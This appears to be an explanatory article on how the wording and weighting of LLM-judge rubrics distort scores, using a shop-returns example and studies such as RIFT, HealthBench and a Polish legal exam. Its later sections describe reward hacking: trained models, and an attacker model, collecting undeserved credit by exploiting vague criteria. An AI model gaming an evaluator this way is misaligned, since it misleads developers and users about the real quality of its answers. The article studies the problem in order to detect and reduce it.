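# Loopholes in the rubrics given to AI judges, and how rubric design distorts scores

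## Judge models, rubrics and the three ways of scoring

A judge model is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers written by people or other models. The prompt usually includes a rubric, which sets out the criteria, score levels and weights the judge has to apply. Developers use the scores to rank models on benchmarks, to filter data and, increasingly, as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, gets a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. A rubric has a loophole when one of its criteria, read literally, gives credit to an answer that defeats the criterion's purpose. Length, polish or keywords can then earn points that the rubric's author meant for something else.

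A judge model is unnecessary when a grader can check an answer directly, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running a program against its tests. Writing, dialogue and safety offer no such check, and a judge with a written rubric has become the usual substitute, as Roy, Pujari and colleagues observe in *PReMISE* (2026). Open-ended questions in medicine and science present the same difficulty. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a good answer to such questions must be correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned.

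An older workaround was to train a separate model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use it to score new ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models learn to score by length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need many comparisons. Explicit criteria were supposed to help with this, and large sets of them now exist. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians, according to a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

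### A running example

This example is an illustration, and no model wrote the answers. A shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes that they bought headphones 45 days ago and asks whether they can return them.

Answer A is curt and right:

> No. We take electronics back for 30 days, and you bought these 45 days ago.

Answer B is long, courteous, well laid out and wrong:

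> Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm sorry the headphones haven't worked out for you. You're still within our 60-day return window for electronics. You can return them by packing them in the original box with all accessories, enclosing your receipt or order number, and bringing the parcel to any of our shops or posting it to us. We'll refund you as soon as it arrives, and we're happy to help if you need anything else.

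Answer C is courteous and well laid out, and decides nothing:

> Thank you for writing to us about your headphones. Whether we can accept a return depends on:
> - the type of product
> - the date of purchase
> - the condition of the item
>
> Our support team will be happy to look at your order and talk you through the options.

The invented 60-day window comes from Roy and colleagues, who use it to show how a judge with a vague rubric ("helpful, factual, and clear") may give a high score to a fluent reply that contradicts the shop's policy. A customer who trusts Answer B makes a wasted trip, and one who reads Answer C learns nothing.

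### What a judge prompt contains

A judge prompt contains the question, the answer, the rubric, rules for applying it and an output format. Some prompts also include a reference answer or background material. In the shop example, the prompt would have to include the return policy, because without it the judge cannot detect that 60 days is wrong.

One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues generated for medical questions shows the level of detail. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. Applying the correct dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each carry a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partially at first carries 4. Showing the calculation and using the patient's own measurements each carry 3, and interpreting one of those measurements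 carries 2. The last criterion, with a weight of −1, describes the mistake of giving the full calculated dose without mentioning its risks.

The rules for applying the criteria also matter, and they differ between projects. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct their judges that a criterion with several parts is met only if the answer meets every part, except when the parts are examples. If a criterion reads "practical ways to reduce household electricity use such as" and then names three, an answer passes if it includes one of them. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, is stricter about wording but more lenient about completeness. Its judge must look for the rubric's own phrasing or something substantially identical and may not infer what the answer leaves unstated, but it gives partial credit for a point that the answer only half covers. An answer that names two of three required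 items would therefore fail the criterion under Mahmoud and colleagues' rules but earn partial credit under those of *PLawBench*.

Roy and colleagues put the general point in a line of notation. Let $J$ be the judge model, $r$ the rubric, $p$ the prompt that the answer responds to and $x$ the answer. The evaluator that a developer actually uses is

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r),$$

so one judge with two different rubrics amounts to two evaluators. A score belongs to the pair, and a statement such as "this judge is 90% accurate" means little until one knows what rubric it had.

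### Holistic, itemised and point-deduction scoring

In **holistic scoring**, the judge reads the rubric and returns one overall score for the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. Their judge sees every criterion with a label for its importance and returns a whole number from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. No one specifies how much a courteous tone counts relative to a correct decision, so the judge decides this separately for each answer.

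A single rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 is coarse. A common refinement uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token it might write next, including each possible rating. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a holistic judge whose score is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If the judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the score is 4.4.

In **itemised scoring**, also called analytic or checklist scoring, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. The judge may assess each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. Either way, the rubric's designer fixes the trade-offs in advance by choosing the weights. Gunjal and colleagues, who also tested this method, used a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake.

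**Point-deduction scoring** starts an answer at full marks, or at some fixed baseline, and subtracts points for each fault the judge finds. Answer B might start at ten and lose however many points the rubric deducts for misstating the shop's policy. If the rubric doesn't list that fault, the answer loses nothing for it. The idea comes from exam marking, and published systems often mix it with itemised scoring. Chen and colleagues' SedarEval, for example, keeps separate lists of items that add points and items that deduct them, so a reader can tell an answer that was right but sloppy from one that was wrong but earned partial credit. The judge prompt in *PLawBench* also has rules for both adding and deducting points.

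### The weighted sum

Most itemised schemes combine the verdicts by some version of a weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues give one that allows for negative weights. For a single answer to a single question it reads

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|}$$

The rubric has $d$ criteria. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, which is positive if the criterion describes something desirable and negative if it describes a fault; $|w_k|$ is the absolute value of the weight. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the description fits the answer and 0 if it does not, even when the criterion describes a fault, so a concise answer gets $g_k = 0$ for "is overly verbose". The first sum adds the weights of the desirable things the answer has, and the second adds the weights of the faults it avoids, because $1-g_k$ equals 1 exactly when the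 fault is absent. Dividing by the total weight puts the score $R$ between 0 and 1, so that scores from long and short rubrics are on the same scale.

The weights in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, add up to 23 once the minus sign is removed. Suppose an answer applies the dosing formula (5), recommends about 150 milliequivalents (5) and shows the calculation (3), but leaves out the other desirable points. It earns 1 more point for not making the listed mistake, so it scores 14/23, or about 0.61.

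In the second sum, the numerator equals $N$, the combined size of the negative weights, plus the weights of the desirable things present, minus the weights of the faults present. Every answer therefore starts with $N$ points and loses some for each fault, so the weighted sum contains a small point-deduction scheme. Answer C asserts almost nothing, so it is unlikely to make any of the false statements the rubric lists. If a third of the rubric's weight were on false statements, Answer C would start with a third of the marks and keep them.

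How often this matters depends on how often designers use negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues define the formula for the general case, but all the weights in their data are positive, so the second sum is empty and $R$ is a plain weighted average. Gunjal and colleagues also use the plain average, rewording each mistake as a virtue ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving it a positive weight. The arithmetic is the same, since an answer that avoids the mistake still gets the points.

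Instead of a strict 0 or 1, some systems use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", which can undo the designer's weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge may correctly separate met from unmet criteria, but by very different margins for different criteria. Suppose that meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6. Even with equal weights, meeting the first raises the total four times as much as meeting the second.

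### What authors mean by "holistic"

Papers use the word "holistic" for three different procedures. Education researchers have a settled usage, which Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. An analytic rubric scores criteria one at a time, while a holistic rubric combines them in a single judgement that is quicker to make but less informative. Several papers on judge models follow this usage. *Autorubric* (2026) defines a holistic rubric as a single score over multiple criteria, the judge prompt of Gunjal and colleagues contains the instruction "Consider all rubrics holistically", and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) labels the method "one holistic score". In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gives a holistic judge a rubric that covers correctness, completeness,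 unsupported detail and resistance to stylistic bias, forbids it to break the answer into separate claims, and asks for one label. Zhang cautions that this instruction limits what the judge writes but does not show what it computes.

Elsewhere, "holistic" means a rating without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues use "rubric-free holistic evaluation" for judges that compare two answers without seeing the criteria that a model trained on. "Rubric-free judging" is the clearer name, although these judges still receive five general dimensions (completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety), with descriptions attached to points on a scale from 1 to 7. They don't receive the list of criteria for the particular question. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) defines holistic evaluation by its output alone,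 as a single overall score or preference reached through intuitive judgement. That definition would fit a judge with or without a rubric.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use "holistic" in yet another sense. Their "whole-rubric (holistic)" judge reads all the criteria in one request but still returns one verdict per criterion, which is itemised scoring done in a single call. Mahmoud and colleagues grade the same way when they use a rubric, but do not call it holistic.

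A claim that "holistic judging" is better or worse than itemised scoring is close to useless unless the reader knows whether the judge had the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on scores from a judge that had the rubric and another on scores from a judge that had only the question and the answer. Both judges returned one number from 1 to 10, so both were holistic in the loosest sense. The model trained on the first judge's scores did better on HealthBench, by up to 31% in relative terms.

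### Two ideas from educational measurement

Exam designers call the thing a test should measure the construct, and they have long had names for the two basic ways a test can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as a driving test would if it never took the candidate onto a busy road. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores vary with something outside the construct, as when a mathematics exam made of long, wordy problems partly measures reading. Aich and colleagues apply both ideas to rubrics for judge models and credit them to the literature on test validity, especially Messick's 1989 work.

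In the shop example, the construct is roughly whether the reply gives the customer a correct and usable answer. A rubric with no criterion for agreement with the return policy underrepresents this construct. A rubric that awards points for headings and bullet lists adds irrelevant variance, at least when one sentence can answer the question. Each problem can make the other worse. For example, if a ten-point rubric gives five points for correctness, three for courtesy and two for layout, layout makes up a fifth of the score. Removing the correctness criterion raises that share to two fifths, even though layout is still worth two points.

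Aich and colleagues also measure underrepresentation and irrelevant variance. They have a language model play five experts who propose objectives for the task, then compare the weight those objectives deserve with the weight the rubric's criteria give them. A large mismatch points to underrepresentation. For irrelevant variance, they add up the share of the rubric's weight on criteria that the model classes as background or irrelevant to the task. Both measures are only as good as the simulated experts, who may well share blind spots with a judge model, but they can be calculated before anyone scores an answer.

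Agreement between judges does not reveal either problem. It measures reliability, the degree to which repeated scoring gives the same result, and a perfectly reliable rubric can still measure the wrong thing. For example, three judges who all give Answer B nine out of ten agree completely, whether or not it deserves that score.

### Ordinary scoring and scoring under pressure

A flawed rubric does more damage when the answers are written to score well on it. Suppose the shop scores last month's replies, which its staff wrote without any thought of a score. If the staff who write courteous, well laid-out replies also tend to look up the policy, a rubric that rewards courtesy and layout would rank the replies fairly well, though for the wrong reason. But if the staff's bonus depends on the score, they have a reason to add a greeting and a bulleted list, which anyone can do whether the reply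 is right or wrong. Courtesy and layout then become less reliable signs of a correct reply.

Reinforcement learning applies this kind of pressure mechanically. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, a judge scored them, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring ones more likely, over 300 rounds. If an invented fact or an extra paragraph tends to raise the score, the model will produce more of them. It can do this without intending to cheat or even seeing the rubric. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained saw only the user's question, and the rubric influenced them only through the scores. Raising the training score while moving away from the quality it is meant to measure is usually called reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues observed it even with a strong judge.

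Pressure can come from people as well. A developer may generate fifty drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or a contestant may read the published rubric and tailor an entry to it. Roy and colleagues create the pressure on purpose, using an attacker model that is shown the text of a criterion and tries to score well while violating its intent. They insist on this separate test because a rubric that predicts people's preferences well on ordinary answers can still give high scores to answers that exploit its wording. Even if the rubric worked well on last month's replies, the shop has little evidence of what will happen once it trains a model on it.

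## How vague wording and missing criteria reward surface features

A bad answer can earn points when the rubric doesn't define a word, doesn't list a fault, or rewards a sign of quality when its author meant to reward the quality itself. In the shop example, these problems together put the wrong reply first.

### Undefined words

Suppose the shop's rubric has a single criterion, "the reply is helpful". Answer B tells the customer how to pack the headphones and where to take them, while Answer A saves the customer a wasted trip. The rubric doesn't specify which kind of help counts, but the judge still has to return a score, so it uses its own interpretation of "helpful".

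*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a judge model must choose one interpretation of terms such as "novel" and "harmful" when it applies them, even though people can legitimately disagree about what they cover. One of the paper's examples is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. It instructs a judge to flag asymmetric coverage, among other problems, and to assign a bias score. But how much coverage each side deserves is often part of the political dispute, and the score alone doesn't show how the judge decided this.

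*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested judges from the Qwen3 family on pairs of answers in which either answer could be better, depending on the criterion. Stating the criterion helped, but the judges were still clearly less accurate when it favored the answer people usually don't prefer. The researchers suspect that the models absorbed crowd preferences in training. Those preferences presumably affect scores even more when the criterion is a word like "helpful". Gunjal and colleagues objected to models trained on people's choices because such preferences can favor length and formatting.

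A rubric can also define each criterion but leave open how to resolve conflicts between them. If one reply is more accurate, another is more courteous, and the rubric gives neither weights nor an order of priority, even error-free scores on both criteria do not determine a winner. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem by giving judges the exact criterion scores instead of answers they might misread. Six open-weight judges (models whose parameters are public) were correct in every case where one answer dominated or the two were level. In 1,345 conflicts that the rubric left undecided, they still picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge.

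### The shop's five criteria

The shop might try to replace "helpful" with something more concrete, at one point per criterion:

| Criterion | Answer A (curt, right) | Answer B (courteous, wrong) | Answer C (courteous, undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States a return window | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Offers a next step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is courteous | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is clearly laid out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
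| **Total** | **2** | **5** | **3** |

In these verdicts, "addresses" means "gives an answer to", which Answer C never does, and "laid out" means visibly arranged in parts, which Answer A's two short sentences are not. Another judge might credit C for discussing the question, which would raise its score to 4, or credit A for being easy to read, which would raise its score to 3. Answer B gets full marks under either reading.

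Most of the rubric's problems come from small wording choices. The invented 60-day window satisfies "a return window", but it would not satisfy "the shop's return window", which is 30 days. "Addresses" requires an answer but not a correct one. Advice to take the headphones back to the shop counts as "a next step" even though the shop will refuse them. All five criteria are presence-based, meaning that they reward an answer for containing something. The rubric has no absence-based criterion, such as "makes no false statement about the returns policy", which would require the answer to be free of a fault.

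Without such a criterion, the false statement raises Answer B's score, which would have been 4 if the answer had left out the return window.

Whoever wrote the rubric probably wanted the correct window but used the mention of any window as a proxy for it. Like courtesy and layout, this proxy can be present in a wrong answer, since an answer can mention a window that is incorrect.

Better wording fixes part of the problem. If the second criterion becomes "states the shop's 30-day window", Answer B drops to 4. If the first also becomes "correctly says that the return is too late", B drops to 3, and if the third becomes "offers a next step that this customer can take", B drops to 2, level with A. But Answer C keeps its 3 points and now comes first, because courtesy, layout and a referral to the support team together outweigh a correct decision. The three rewritten criteria are sound, but the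 weights are still faulty.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich and colleagues name these faults and several others in RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. Three experts wrote free-form critiques of real rubrics, and a language model grouped the critiques into candidate categories. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, until further rubrics produced no new categories. The study used 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, with 255 expert annotations.

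Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria make scoring inconsistent. The other six failures affect what the rubric measures. Most of the examples below are adapted from the paper.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An evaluative word has no objective anchor | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without a reference, source or procedure | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, with no list of the right totals |
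| Non-atomic criterion | One item bundles several requirements and allows no consistent partial credit | A single ten-point item for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | No criterion tests something the task requires | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line; the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling |
| Rigid criterion | The rubric is stricter or narrower than the task | Code for reading a data file must use one particular software library |
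| Redundant criteria | Several criteria score the same thing | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackability | An answer can reach the top score by inflating a proxy | Five points for ten advantages and five for ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Misaligned criterion | The rubric tests the wrong objective or assumes something false | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
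| Miscalibrated weighting | Secondary points can offset failure at the main task | In a decision memo, the file name, one statistic and clear headings earn five points each, and the recommendation earns one |

In the last example, a memo without a recommendation would keep 15 of the 16 points. Aich and colleagues call the share of points kept after such a failure "failure score retention".

Distinguishing the categories matters because they need different repairs. "Helpful" is subjective, and a definition or a few examples would fix it. "States the correct return window" is clear, but it is ungrounded unless the judge also has the returns policy. A rubric is hackable if an answer could easily get full marks and still be poor or fail the task. Answer B is one such answer. A rubric can ask for a minimum number of items without being hackable if it also controls their quality. Aich and colleagues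 accept a rubric that gives one point for each of five study tips, because each tip must be distinct and come with a concrete example of its use.

Redundant criteria can also increase the weight given to polish. If a rubric scores clarity under three different names, a fluent answer gets credit for it three times.

### Faults in medical rubrics

Experts who write rubrics make these mistakes too, though it is hard to say how often. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied an earlier, eight-category version of RIFT to HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Five language models, deciding by majority vote, found that the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the conversation called for, and that 16.4% of the criteria were subjective. Gaps are not surprising when each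 conversation has only about two criteria.

No human experts checked these labels, and the five models often disagreed. The share of rubrics they called hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The models agreed poorly on whether a criterion was faulty, but fairly well on whether an answer met it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged between 0.08 and 0.30 when assessing criteria, depending on the fault, and reached between 0.74 and 0.88 when using the criteria to grade answers.

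Dixit and Hosseini tested one fault in the medical criteria, many of which give full credit for "at least one of the following". They split each of these into separate criteria that shared the points equally, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by between 8.2 and 15.9 points out of 100. In 52 of 219 such criteria, the answer had met exactly one item on the list and received all the points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores on the affected conversations by 18.9 points, because answers now got partial credit. The ranking of the six models under test did not change. A lower score does not prove that the old one was wrong because, as Dixit and Hosseini concede, the physician may have wanted only one item from the list.

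### Planting faults on purpose

Aich and colleagues avoided the problem of uncertain labels by creating the faults themselves. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, which covers professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line tasks. A language model or a simple script planted one kind of fault in each copy. To make a rubric hackable, for instance, the model replaced a criterion's real test with a check for a keyword, a heading or a count. Planting each of eight kinds of fault in half of every rubric's criteria produced 480 corrupted variants. Milder and more severe versions for 15 of the rubrics added 240, for a total of 720.

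For every rubric they calculated 17 quality signals. One of these, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975. If $n_i$ of $N$ experts call criterion $i$ essential, its ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}.$$

The panel again consisted of five simulated experts. A criterion gets a ratio of 1 if all five call it essential, 0.2 if three do, and −1 if none do. Hackable criteria, such as those that check for a keyword or a word count, lowered a rubric's average ratio more than any other fault did, because the simulated experts rarely called them essential. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was −2.83, where 0.8 in either direction conventionally counts as large.

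A simple statistical classifier used the changes in the 17 signals to identify which of the eight faults was present, and was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It mostly confused subjective criteria with ungrounded ones, and misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which was shown the task and the rubric and asked to name the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time. It missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A designer who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric is therefore likely to be told of a fault even when there is none.

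The gap between 75.0% and 56.7% overstates how much the signals would help in practice. The classifier was trained on labelled examples and compared each damaged rubric with its clean original. Claude had no original and also had to consider the possibility that nothing was wrong. A designer normally has no clean original either, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis would then require norms from a large set of rubrics.

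Merging criteria into bundles makes a rubric worse, but it considerably raised one of the signals, a measure of average relevance (*d* = 1.50), because each bundle relates to more of the task. Generating rubrics to maximize that measure would therefore produce more and more bundles.

Eight of the nine faults change the text of the criteria. For the ninth, miscalibrated weighting, Aich and colleagues also examined the undamaged rubrics, comparing the order of the experts' weights with how essential the panel considered each criterion. Twelve of the 60 rubrics could not be compared because the panel rated all their criteria equally. Among the other 48, the agreement was weakly positive on average, but in 10 rubrics the less essential criteria tended to get more points. The panel consisted of five simulated experts, and the real expert who set the weights may be right where they differ, so the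 finding is better read as a list of rubrics to check.

### Editing flawed answers to fit the rubric

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested whether flawed answers score higher when they match the rubric's terms. They describe a "criteria loophole bias", in which a judge with a rubric becomes more likely to overlook whatever the rubric does not specify. If that is right, a judge with an incomplete rubric can do worse than one with no rubric.

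Li and colleagues' basic test had 1,056 pairs of answers, each with a known better and worse one. A language model edited the worse answer to suit the rubric while keeping its flaws. Six judges given the rubric picked the better answer in 67% to 74% of the original pairs and 64% to 71% of the edited ones, with each judge's accuracy falling by 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points. But the edits also misled most of the judges when they had no rubric. The rubric itself had a small effect. It improved accuracy on the original pairs for five of the six judges, by up to 3.3 points, and reduced it on the edited pairs for all six, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. One reason may be that these rubrics also rewarded substance. The printed sample, for open-ended questions, puts 45% of the weight on factual accuracy.

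They found larger effects in creative writing, where the rubrics were more open to interpretation. An edit succeeded if it raised the score by at least half a point. Depending on the judge, 15% to 29% of edits did so. Unedited answers gained as much 4% to 19% of the time, presumably because scores vary from one run to the next. Compared with that baseline, editing made a half-point gain more likely by about 8 to 12 percentage points for each judge.

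Li and colleagues also tried role-playing dialogues, which their judges scored by deducting points for specific faults. They report negligible bias there, which they attribute to the precision of the scoring rules. Their figures show little or no bias for three of the five judges, whose success rates stayed at or near the baseline. For the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the rates roughly doubled, from 15% to 30% and from 13% to 25%. The role-playing results also aren't directly comparable with the creative writing results, because the edits were made by a different method and had to raise the score by a different amount to count as successful.

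### A judge and a committee mark the same exam

Lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, sit a written exam in which they draft a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the 2025 exam. The official committee marked the models' work. GPT-4o also marked it, using a set of correct answers to the case and eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

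| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), committee | Legal provisions (of 30), GPT-4o | Language (of 10), committee | Language (of 10), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o's totals were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's were 29 points apart, so the judge gave nearly the same mark to a weak attempt and to one that the committee considered fit for disqualification. GPT-4o and the committee gave similar language scores to GPT-4.1 and Claude, but disagreed most on law. The committee found that the documents cited provisions that did not exist and others that did not apply. Its members admitted that the documents had looked legally sound at first, and that they noticed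 the errors only on closer reading.

The rubric had the right criterion, an item on legal provisions that covers selecting and interpreting the law correctly and applying it accurately to the facts. No other item carries more points. But the item does not describe the work that deserves 0, 10 or 28 out of 30. In RIFT's terms, the scale has no anchors, so a judge can score from a general impression of competence. However, GPT-4o had the correct answers, including the relevant articles of the law, so it may have misapplied a criterion that was clear enough. Three answers and one judge are too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

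The committee also knew that language models had written the answers, which may have made it harsher, though its members denied that it did. Such a bias would have to be very strong to account for gaps of 51 to 77 points, and it would not explain why GPT-4o barely distinguished between the three.

### When padding does not pay

Surface features do not always raise scores. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 short answers from a test of skills such as teamwork and problem-solving, then scored them again. Their system uses GPT-5 models to look for specific features in each answer, such as a proposal for resolving a conflict. A regression then combines the features, using weights fitted to ratings by trained people. The test is designed not to measure writing quality.

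Pasting a second copy of the answer below the first doubled its length and lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5 (*d* = −0.24). Earlier researchers had found that the same trick raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale with an older kind of automated scorer. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not change their scores. Random spelling errors had little effect until they reached about 30% of characters, when text is barely legible to a person. Making sentences simpler or more elaborate also made little difference.

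Using a language model in a scoring system therefore does not automatically reward length or polish. The design probably explains much of this result. The system checked for particular behaviours and used human ratings to set the weight of each, so padding could earn few points. A judge that gives one score for a "helpful" reply lacks this protection. The study covers a single system, and both authors work for the company that runs the test.

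Two of Walsh and Ivan's results fit the account of loopholes quite well. Adding one stock sentence, a promise to approach the situation respectfully and without judgement, raised the average score slightly, to 3.28 (*d* = 0.16), although the sentence didn't apply that attitude to the case. They also paired answers with the wrong questions. The average fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill, even though the answers were about another situation. Signs of collaboration evidently earned some credit even when they had nothing to do with the problem. Because Walsh and Ivan chose each alteration in advance, their study doesn't show how much a writer could gain by trying many stock phrases and keeping the ones that raised the score.

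## Whether the fault lies in the judge or in the rubric

Answer B got full marks on the shop's five criteria even though it invented the return window. One explanation is that the judge wasn't good enough. Every written instruction leaves things out, and a competent reader infers them from the instruction's purpose. Nobody who works at the shop would accept a made-up 60 days as meeting "states a return window", and a judge with the returns policy in its prompt shouldn't either. If this is right, most loopholes should close as judge models improve, without anyone rewriting the criteria.

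The other explanation is that the rubric is at fault and the judge did what the shop asked. Answer B states a return window and meets the other four criteria, so even a perfect judge would give it five out of five. On this view, a better judge would only apply the flawed rubric more consistently. A judge that took points off for the false statement would be enforcing a rule the shop never wrote, and the shop couldn't predict which other unwritten rules it might enforce.

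The disagreement is partly about what it means to apply a rubric. *PLawBench* instructs its judge to look for the rubric's wording and infer nothing, which makes the rubric's author responsible for every gap in the wording. A prompt that told the judge to enforce each criterion's purpose would shift some of that responsibility to the judge. Researchers can test the rest of the disagreement by changing only the judge or only the rubric and measuring how much the results change.

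### Changing the judge, changing the rubric

*Judging the Judges* trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same medical rubrics, once with each of five judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. GPT-4o-mini graded this test and was also one of the five training judges, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the paper reports a similar spread, from 0.345 to 0.406, for models trained on science rubrics and tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions that need no judge.

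*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites an even wider range. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave almost the same marks as cheaper ones.

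Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Deleting the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Deleting the official answer too lowered the agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and raised the marks by about 7% of the maximum. For the shop, this suggests that giving the judge the returns policy may matter more than refining the five criteria. But Lin used no human graders, and judges can agree on a wrong mark. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had the correct answers and still failed to tell a weak attempt from a much worse one.

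The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lin's judges graded answers that no one had tailored to them, whereas training pushes a model towards whatever its judge over-rewards. A negligible difference between judges in an exam can therefore become large by the end of training. Lin's cheap judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are also much newer than GPT-4o-mini.

### Measuring the judge's share

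Mahmoud and colleagues tried to measure the two kinds of fault separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. In each subject, one run used scores from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and the other used scores from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and much more expensive one. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades did not affect training.

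Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors favoured the answer. In science, it gave credit that the panel refused in 19.8% of verdicts and refused credit that the panel gave in only 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* describes excess leniency as the usual failure of rubric judges. It is also the more dangerous error in training, because a model can learn to collect undeserved credit.

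The training judge and the panel grade the same answers using the same rubric and grading instructions. A missing criterion therefore cannot explain a disagreement between them, though a vague one might.

To track the disagreement, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each model on 300 questions after every 25 steps of training. They looked only at credit that was new since the previous test, because this is what training has just taught the model to earn. Let $C_t$ be the set of criteria, across all 300 questions, that the training judge credits at test $t$ but did not credit at the test before. Let $U_t$ be the criteria in $C_t$ that all three panel members reject, and let $w_c$ be the weight of criterion $c$. The exploitation rate is

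$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in U_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}.$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5. The rate is 5/10, or 50%. If a single panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would have been zero. Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because a rejection counts only if it is unanimous. That description is fair as long as the panel as a whole isn't too strict.

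| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the entire panel rejected. This rate leaves out credit the model had earned earlier, so it isn't the share of the total score that was undeserved. The rate rose in this run but not in the runs with the strong judge, although some increase might be expected in all of them once the model has picked up the easy criteria and only hard ones remain.

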